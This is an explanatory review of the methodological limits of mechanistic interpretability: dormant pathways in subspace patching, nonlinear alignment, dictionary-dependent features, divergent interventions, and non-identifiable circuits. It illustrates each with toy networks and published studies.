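Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and answers yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Their high-level model compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results. In the first layer, DAS found subspaces with an IIA of 100%, compared with 73% for the best alignment with groups of neurons and 50% for guessing. The subspace for the first comparison contained no smaller subspace that represented the first object, so the network seems to represent the comparison itself.

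In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues used a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS again reached an IIA of 100%, for a variable recording whether the first word implies the second, but this time the subspace split almost perfectly into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 98%. The subspace recorded the two words, and later layers could compute the relation from them. A perfect IIA therefore doesn't rule out a more detailed description with different variables.

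### Dormant pathways

DAS looks for any direction that produces the desired output, which may not be a direction that the network uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with a network that copies a number *x* through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The third unit holds *x* and passes it to the output. The first also holds *x* but is disconnected, so changing it never affects the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always 0 in ordinary runs but would affect the output if set to any other value.

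Now take the direction **v** = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected and dormant units. To patch along **v**, we replace only the base activation's component in that direction:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + (\mathbf{v} \cdot h_{\text{source}} - \mathbf{v} \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,\mathbf{v}$$

With a base input of 3 and a source input of 5, the patch changes the hidden state from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output is 2 + 3 = 5. Patching the third unit would give the same output, even though **v** doesn't involve that unit. The first unit differs between the two inputs, and the patch uses that difference to switch on the second unit.

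Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to search for a single direction that encodes the position of the names in IOI prompts, and patched between prompts that differ only in the order of the first two names. They ran one search over the hidden neurons of the layer 8 MLP at the final position. This MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. It has 3,072 hidden neurons and only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations are disconnected.

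| Patched at the final position | Fall in logit difference | Runs in which the model chose the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. Removing the direction's disconnected part, which can't affect the output by itself, eliminated most of that effect. Removing the corresponding part of the residual stream direction lowered its effect only to 127.5%, and Makelov and colleagues consider that direction faithful to the model's computation.

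The MLP might instead contain two subspaces that both carry the position signal and normally cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically equivalent, but find it implausible because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would then have to contain such a pair.

The same mathematics applies to editing facts in language models. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a common kind of small weight edit. Such an edit can therefore change a model's answer by activating a dormant pathway, which would explain why earlier researchers could edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them.

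In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

The three-unit network supports the objection to the definition. The hidden state's component along **v** is *x*/√2, and the output weight along **v** is √2, so **v** transmits exactly *x*. We can choose new axes so that one is **v**, another is disconnected and the last is dormant. The third unit is then a combination of the disconnected and dormant axes. Fixing either **v** or the third unit removes all of the input's effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are artificial in this network, but reply that in a real transformer, new axes of this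 kind would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream, which is a separate part of the architecture.

Makelov and colleagues establish that a successful subspace patch isn't enough to show that the network ordinarily uses the subspace. In the layer 8 MLP, patching the whole component also provides evidence against the network ordinarily using it. Wu and colleagues establish a narrower point, that we can't reject an explanation merely because its direction splits into a disconnected part and a dormant part.

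### Nonlinear alignments

DAS uses a rotation, which assumes that each variable occupies a linear subspace. Networks compute nonlinear functions, so nothing guarantees this, and it seems natural to allow more flexible maps. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map's complexity, we can align any algorithm for a task with any network that meets these conditions:

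- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every layer's activations identify the input exactly.
- Some activation at every layer would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in order.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends largely on the second condition, which is closely related to the determinism that caused problems for causal faithfulness. If an activation identifies the input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute every variable that the algorithm would compute from that input. After an interchange, the map only has to return some activation that makes the network produce the same output as the algorithm, so the network itself needn't compute any of the algorithm's intermediate variables.

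Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps on real networks. When the task was to compare two pairs of objects, rotations did much worse in the third layer than in the first, but nonlinear maps were nearly perfect in every layer. From the rotations alone, we might have concluded that the comparisons existed only early in the network. But the most complex maps still had an IIA above 80% on an untrained network.

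The IOI experiments used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and an algorithm with one intermediate variable, the order of the names. Nonlinear maps reached 100% on models with random weights. These maps could also align the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves its task.

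The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it works on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues call the map in their proof a form of extreme overfitting. In their experiments, even the nonlinear maps stayed near 50% for an algorithm that stores the first object. The information seemed to be present in the activations, so Sutter and colleagues think these maps had too little capacity.

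The complexity of the map is still informative. The largest Pythia model began to do IOI after about 3,000 training steps. Simple nonlinear maps became perfect only as training advanced, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. Training therefore seems to put the variable into a form that simple maps can recover. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

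Using a rotation reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to untrained networks, it couldn't raise the IIA of small ones, but it reached higher IIA as the hidden layer grew to many times the size of the 16-number input. An untrained network of the same size is therefore a useful control, because only IIA above the control's can reflect what the trained network has learned.

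### Features that depend on dictionary size

Sparse autoencoders learn a dictionary of features from the activations alone, without needing a high-level model. Some researchers have hoped that these features would be the network's natural units. If they are, a larger dictionary should add missing features without splitting the existing ones.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a second autoencoder on the directions that the first had learned. Features from a large dictionary were often combinations of features from a smaller one. As an invented example, a feature for French novelists might combine features for France, fiction and people. Leask and colleagues also used a method they call stitching to show that the dictionaries are incomplete.

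A graph built from these features therefore depends on the size of the dictionary. A node in one graph could correspond to several in another, and pinning it would hold all of them fixed. Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for natural units by other methods or choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

### Zero, average and resampled values

After choosing a variable, we have to decide what value to give it. Zero, an average and a value from another prompt (a resampled value) differ in how realistic they are.

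| Replacement | Does the component take this value in ordinary runs? | Does this value occur together with the rest of the network's state? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Rarely | Rarely |
| Average over prompts | Only if the average is itself an ordinary value | Rarely |
| Resampled value | Yes | Only if some prompt produces both |

Setting a variable to its average can be as artificial as setting it to zero. If the days of the week are represented as points on a circle, their average is the centre, which doesn't correspond to any day. Later components may respond to that point in a way they never respond to a real day.

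Resampling guarantees a realistic value for the component but not a realistic state for the network. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with states that fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the disc, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside it, √2 from the centre. They prove that such exchanges always produce ordinary states only if every combination of the coordinates' values is an ordinary state. The same argument applies if each coordinate is the whole output of a head. Heads respond to the same prompt, so many combinations of their outputs never occur.

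These combinations can produce false evidence. In another of their examples, the sign of *y* determines a network's decision:

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + 0.5h_3 + 0.5h_4$$

In ordinary runs, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are always equal, so they cancel and only *h*₃ and *h*₄ matter. Suppose the base state is (1, 1, 1, 1), with *y* = 1, and the source state is (3, 3, −1, −1), with *y* = −1. If we patch only *h*₂, the state becomes (1, 3, 1, 1) and *y* falls to −1. The decision flips, so *h*₂ looks like the deciding variable, even though every value we used was realistic. Patching *h*₁ and *h*₂ together would have left *y* at 1. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models.

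We can't entirely avoid unrealistic combinations of values. A network's activations usually identify the prompt, so nearly every partial patch creates a state that no prompt would produce. Replacing everything at one layer with its value on another prompt guarantees an ordinary state, but we learn nothing about individual components that way. To separate a component's effect from the effects of others that normally vary with it, we have to give them values that don't normally occur together. The relevant questions are how far the patched state is from ordinary ones and whether later layers respond to the difference.

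### How far do interventions move activations?

Grant and colleagues call a patched activation divergent if it falls outside the range of ordinary ones. They measured divergence with the earth mover's distance, which pairs up the points of two sets so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible, then takes that average. As a baseline, they compared ordinary activations with the ordinary activations that each intervention was meant to imitate.

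They tested three interventions on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first added the average difference between two conditions to an activation, the second replaced activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and the third patched subspaces found by Boundless DAS. All three produced more divergence than the baseline. None of them exchanged whole heads between prompts, so we can't tell from these results how far the standard IOI experiments move a model from its ordinary states.

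Some divergence is harmless. In the three-unit copying network, patching the third unit's value from a run on input 5 into a run on input 3 gives the state (3, 0, 5). This state never occurs in ordinary runs, where the first and third units are always equal. But the output ignores the first unit, so the network behaves as it would on input 5. Grant and colleagues point out that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. A change that leaves a layer's output intact could still mislead us about the weights inside the layer.

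Divergence becomes a problem when it activates a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a network in which three hidden units take a state of four numbers as input. Each unit outputs zero unless its input is positive, and the network predicts class A if the sum of the outputs is above zero. Each class has two ordinary states. The intervention adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a class B state to change its class to A.

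| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the A states: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

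The intervention succeeds both times, but on the first B state it works only through unit 3, which is inactive for every ordinary input. Moving that patched state to the nearest mixture of A states deactivates unit 3, and the network outputs B again. Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that the original effect came from divergence. However, the nearest mixture is the average of the two A states, which the network also fails to classify as A. Restricting patched states to averages of ordinary states therefore doesn't guarantee ordinary behaviour.

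A divergent state can also look harmless until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context signal. After the same patch on the first B state, the network chooses A when the signal is below 0.75 and C when it is higher. With any of the four ordinary states, the network would choose C only if the signal exceeded 1.25. An experiment that used only signals below 0.75 would miss this difference.

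### Reducing divergence

Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of DAS to keep patched activations closer to ordinary ones. For each patch, they average the ordinary activations that have the high-level variable values the patch should produce, and penalise the patched activation's distance from that average. With Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering the IIA.

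They also tried a version that applies the penalty only to the directions carrying the high-level variables and drops the usual training on outputs. On artificial data with ten classes, the earth mover's distance along these directions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while the IIA was above 99% either way. The subspaces also worked better on classes left out of training. Differences in divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on those classes, which suggests that divergence matters in practice, at least in this simple setting.

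The penalty doesn't distinguish harmful from harmless divergence, and even a small distance can activate a silent unit. Its target is also an average, which the network may not process as it would an ordinary state. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence that affects later layers and repeating interventions in different contexts, although nobody could test every context. They have no general method for deciding when a divergence undermines a particular claim.

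## Can different graphs fit the same evidence?

Even if every patch left the network in an ordinary state and we measured every effect exactly, several graphs might still fit the results. With observational data, this happens because of Markov equivalence, which interventions can often resolve. Circuits have a further problem, because a network may contain several routes that could each produce the behaviour alone.

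### Two copies of one signal

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on the statistics of interpretability research, gives a very small example. The input *X* is 0 or 1, and the components *A* and *B* each copy *X*. The output *Y* is 1 if either component is 1, so *Y* always equals *X*.

An estimand is the exact quantity a study aims to find. With *X* = 1 as the clean input and *X* = 0 as the counterfactual, the noising effect of *A* is one estimand and its denoising effect is another. Because the network is an OR gate, the noising effect is 0 and the denoising effect is 1, and anyone who runs both experiments will get these values.

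Another estimand is the circuit that produces the behaviour. To test a candidate, we set every component outside it to 0 and compare its output with the network's:

| Components kept | *X* = 0 | *X* = 1 | *X* = 0, *A* set to 1 | *X* = 0, *B* set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *A* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *B* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *A* and *B* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

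On ordinary inputs (the first two columns of outputs), three candidates match the network perfectly. They form an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that fit the available evidence equally well. An estimand is identifiable if the evidence and the stated assumptions leave only one possible answer. The noising effect of *A* is therefore identifiable, but the circuit is not.

*A* and *B* are interchangeable, so we can't choose between them by preferring the smallest circuit, or by any other rule that treats them alike. Preferring the smallest circuit would also discard the circuit with both components, the only one that matches the network in every column.

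The last two columns add interventions on single components. If *X* is 0 and we set *A* to 1, the network outputs 1. A circuit containing only *B* wrongly predicts 0, because it does not include *A*. The same test with *B* rules out the circuit containing only *A*, so these interventions make the circuit identifiable.

To state this in general, let μ be a distribution over questions *q* about the network *N*. The network's answer is *q*(*N*), a candidate explanation *e* predicts *S*ₑ(*q*), and *D* measures how far apart the two answers are. The error of the explanation is

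$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(N),\, S_e(q))\big]$$

and the explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest error. Suppose *X* is a fair coin and we ask five questions equally often: what the network outputs when we leave it alone, and when we set *A* to 0, *A* to 1, *B* to 0 or *B* to 1. The empty circuit is wrong 70% of the time, *A* or *B* alone 20%, and both together never. When some candidate answers every question correctly, adding questions can only shrink the equivalence class.

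Interventions on single components aren't always enough, though. Suppose five components copy *X* and the output follows the majority. A circuit that leaves out any one of them still matches the network under every single-component intervention, because at least three components still carry the correct value. The complete circuit and the five smaller ones therefore fit the evidence equally well until we change two components at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that its example was easy because the interventions that would separate the candidates were already known. Finding such interventions in a large network is an open problem.

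### A component's effect and its role

The same distinction applies to head 9.9 in the IOI circuit. Its noising and denoising effects are very different, but both are well defined once we fix the model, the prompts, the patch and the output measure. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, such mediation effects are identifiable, but the mechanism's location is not, even when one component has a large effect, because other components might do the same job.

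More prompts make our estimate of the average effect more precise, but they don't help us choose between two circuits that behave identically on every prompt. For that, we need either a different kind of experiment or an assumption that excludes one of the circuits.

### Counting explanations in small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how large these equivalence classes can be. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or (XOR), then enumerated every possible circuit. They ran each circuit as a separate network, without the neurons and connections outside it, and found 85 that gave the right answer on every validation input.

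They then interpreted each neuron as a logic gate, but one neuron can fit several gates. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one input is 1, and 2 when both are 1. If we count activations above 0.5 as "on", the neuron computes OR, but with a cut-off of 1.5 it computes AND. The next layer may rule out some interpretations, but the 85 circuits still had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

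Starting with the algorithm didn't give a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues looked for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps of two algorithms for computing XOR. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search covered only the sparser circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

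These counts probably include many nested circuits, just as our example counted *A* alone separately from *A* and *B* together, so they don't mean that the networks had thousands of unrelated mechanisms. Matching outputs on ordinary inputs also failed to separate the candidates in that example. But the 159 matches passed a stricter test that included interventions.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many. But the part they searched had only three neurons in each hidden layer, so this is limited evidence about large networks.

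### Trying to break the ties

Informal experiments on an even smaller XOR network, with two hidden layers of two neurons, tested whether further evidence could single out one circuit. Several sets of neurons reproduced XOR perfectly. Testing the two best candidates on noisy and extreme inputs did not clearly distinguish them.

Interventions on neurons within the circuits slightly favoured one candidate when the new values were close to ordinary ones. Extreme values were less useful. Most circuits passed when the intervention was on a neuron they contained, probably because the neurons saturated and the differences disappeared. Interventions on neurons outside the circuit changed the network's behaviour in ways that none of the candidates predicted.

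The experiments then patched whole circuits between clean and counterfactual inputs. Several candidate circuits got perfect scores when the patch replaced the circuit itself, whether by noising or denoising. When the patch replaced everything outside the circuit instead, one set of neurons scored highest. But circuits with those neurons but different connections still tied, so the experiments identified the graph's nodes but not its edges.

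### Different circuits with the same function

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but we can extract several and test whether they are interchangeable. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a sequence, producing "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers built a set of prompts from text tokens in each of four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a control set with a natural mixture. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each model, which gave 75 circuits.

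Circuits found with tokens from different frequency bands had different edges, and those found with rare text tokens were larger. These differences don't show that the model handles rare and common words differently, because edges found in only one band also helped on the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also gave no reliable evidence that the computations differed.

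To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these models, they confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components, and their tests detected differences in both structure and function.

This non-uniqueness is milder than in the XOR networks, because most of the copying circuits seem to contain the same working core and differ mainly in which additional edges ACDC happened to keep. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore suggest repeating the search and retaining only the edges that appear in most runs. Their tests could miss advantages smaller than about one to three percentage points of accuracy, and didn't cover differences between positions or between features within a component.

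A lenient test can also make poor circuits look equivalent to good ones. When testing a circuit, many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component with at least one outgoing edge in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

Conversely, the same output doesn't imply the same mechanism. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives the example of sorting algorithms, which produce identical lists by different steps. Olah is concerned that the trained substitutes researchers use for a model's components, as in attribution graphs, could reproduce a component's output by a different method. The graph would then describe the substitute's mechanism instead of the model's.

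### Pearl's three levels

Some disagreements about what a circuit explains arise because the evidence answers a different question from the one the researcher asked. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, classify claims using three levels that Judea Pearl distinguished. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

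| Level | Question | What a positive answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict refusal? | We can read refusal from this layer |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions |
| Counterfactual | The model answered this harmful prompt. Would a particular change have made it refuse? | The change would have caused refusal in this run |

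Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one. For example, a classifier might predict refusal perfectly from activations that have no effect on whether the model refuses.

We can test a counterfactual claim about a network by rerunning the network on the same prompt with the specified change. If the claim is that the model would refuse, and it does, we have verified the claim for that prompt. If the model chooses its words at random, we also need to reuse the same random numbers. Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". This is true of patients, but in their own description of the third level, they accept that we can verify such claims about a network for a single forward pass.

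They also treat necessity as the counterfactual claim that ablating a set of components would have changed the output on a particular input. We can check this too with one ablated run. They object that we need a structural model specifying what stays fixed. The network's code provides the model, but we do have to choose what to hold fixed. Ablating head 9.9 while its backups respond measures a different effect from ablating it with the backups held fixed, and we can run both experiments.

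The difficulty is greater for counterfactuals about concepts. To find out whether the model would have refused if it had regarded the request as harmful, we have to know which activations represent "harmful" and what values they should take. Several mappings between the concept and the activations may fit the evidence, and we can't determine which is right by rerunning the prompt. The answer for one prompt also doesn't establish what would happen on others. So the objection applies to many claims researchers want to make, but not to the result of a fully specified patch.

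In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues coded 186 claims from 50 papers and found that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the evidence supported. For instance, some papers used patching results to describe "the circuit" for a behaviour. The count depends on how the coders interpreted ordinary verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". Joshi and colleagues attribute the gaps between wording and evidence to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings. Evidence from a higher level of Pearl's causal hierarchy wouldn't justify the word "the" either, because we could know exactly what a circuit does on every prompt without knowing whether another circuit would do as well.

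### Do researchers state their assumptions?

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that researchers should list the assumptions behind their causal claims. For activation patching, they name three: the circuit includes every relevant pathway, patching doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and the output measure captures the behaviour of interest. They want researchers to test at least one assumption and explain how their conclusions would change if it failed.

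Lin and Liu examined ten papers, none of which had a section devoted to identification assumptions, though six discussed some of their assumptions elsewhere. Five used a measure such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately explaining why the measure identified the mechanism, and three others did so in part. But Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately rather than at random, and only one person coded them.

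In a second audit, two coders assessed 30 papers and again found no such section. This adds little to the first result, because the coders had only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, and an abstract would rarely reveal whether a paper has a section on assumptions. The coders also often disagreed about partial disclosure, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that substituted a performance measure for an identification argument, depending on how they resolved the disagreements.

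We therefore can't tell from the audits how common these omissions are in the field. But the argument for stating assumptions doesn't depend on the counts. If a paper states its assumption that no other pathway is sufficient, readers know which experiment would refute its claim.

### Tests against random baselines

A circuit with a high score may still be no better than one we could have found by chance. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, propose three statistical tests:

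- Equivalence: the circuit should perform as well as the full model on a random input from the task.
- Independence: the performance of everything outside the circuit should be statistically independent of the full model's performance.
- Minimality: the circuit should contain no unnecessary edges.

The minimality test compares the effect of removing an edge from the original circuit with the effect of removing one of the random edges added to it. If removing the original edge has no greater effect, that edge is probably unnecessary. The test also corrects for the number of edges tested. Without this correction, testing 443 edges at the 5% level would wrongly flag about 22 as unnecessary, even if all of them were needed.

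Redundancy makes these tests hard to satisfy, as the two-copy network shows. If we use *Y* as the score, the circuit containing only *A* passes equivalence and minimality but fails independence, because *B* alone follows the network's output perfectly. The circuit with both components passes equivalence and independence but fails minimality, because removing either component changes nothing. No circuit passes all three tests, even though we know exactly how the network works. A failed test can come from redundancy in the network as well as from a mistake in the circuit.

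*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a different baseline, which is to apply the whole method to networks with random weights. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which a brain scan of a dead salmon appeared to show responses to pictures of people, because the analysis didn't correct for multiple comparisons. If *T* is the explanation's score and *B* is the number of random networks, the *p*-value is

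$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b^{\text{random}} \ge T^{\text{trained}}\}}{B+1}$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper demonstrates the test on classifiers that predict the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations. At every layer, the classifiers did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than classifiers trained on the activations of 100 randomised networks. The demonstrations concern classifiers, so they can't be used to estimate how many published circuits would fail the test.

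This test can rule out explanations that a random network would support equally well, but it can't distinguish between rival explanations of a trained network that all pass.

### Is a unique circuit necessary?

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation needs only to be useful. On this view, it doesn't matter that several circuits fit the evidence if the one we have can predict or control behaviour. They point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

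Whether a non-unique circuit is good enough depends on what we want to do with it. In the two-copy network, the circuit containing only *A* predicts the output for every ordinary input. It also correctly predicts that setting *A* to 1 turns the output on. But it wrongly predicts that setting *A* to 0 always turns the output off, when this has no effect while *B* is still 1. If the output were a harmful behaviour, someone relying on this circuit might wrongly think they had disabled it.

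Joshi and colleagues similarly object to judging explanations only by their success on test tasks. That success supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would pass the same tests but fail in use. They cite classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features that worked on their original data but failed when the data changed.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole equivalence class when the evidence can't narrow it to one explanation. For the two-copy network, the report would say that either copy is enough to produce the output. This is more useful than naming one circuit because it shows that we may have to disable both copies to stop the behaviour.
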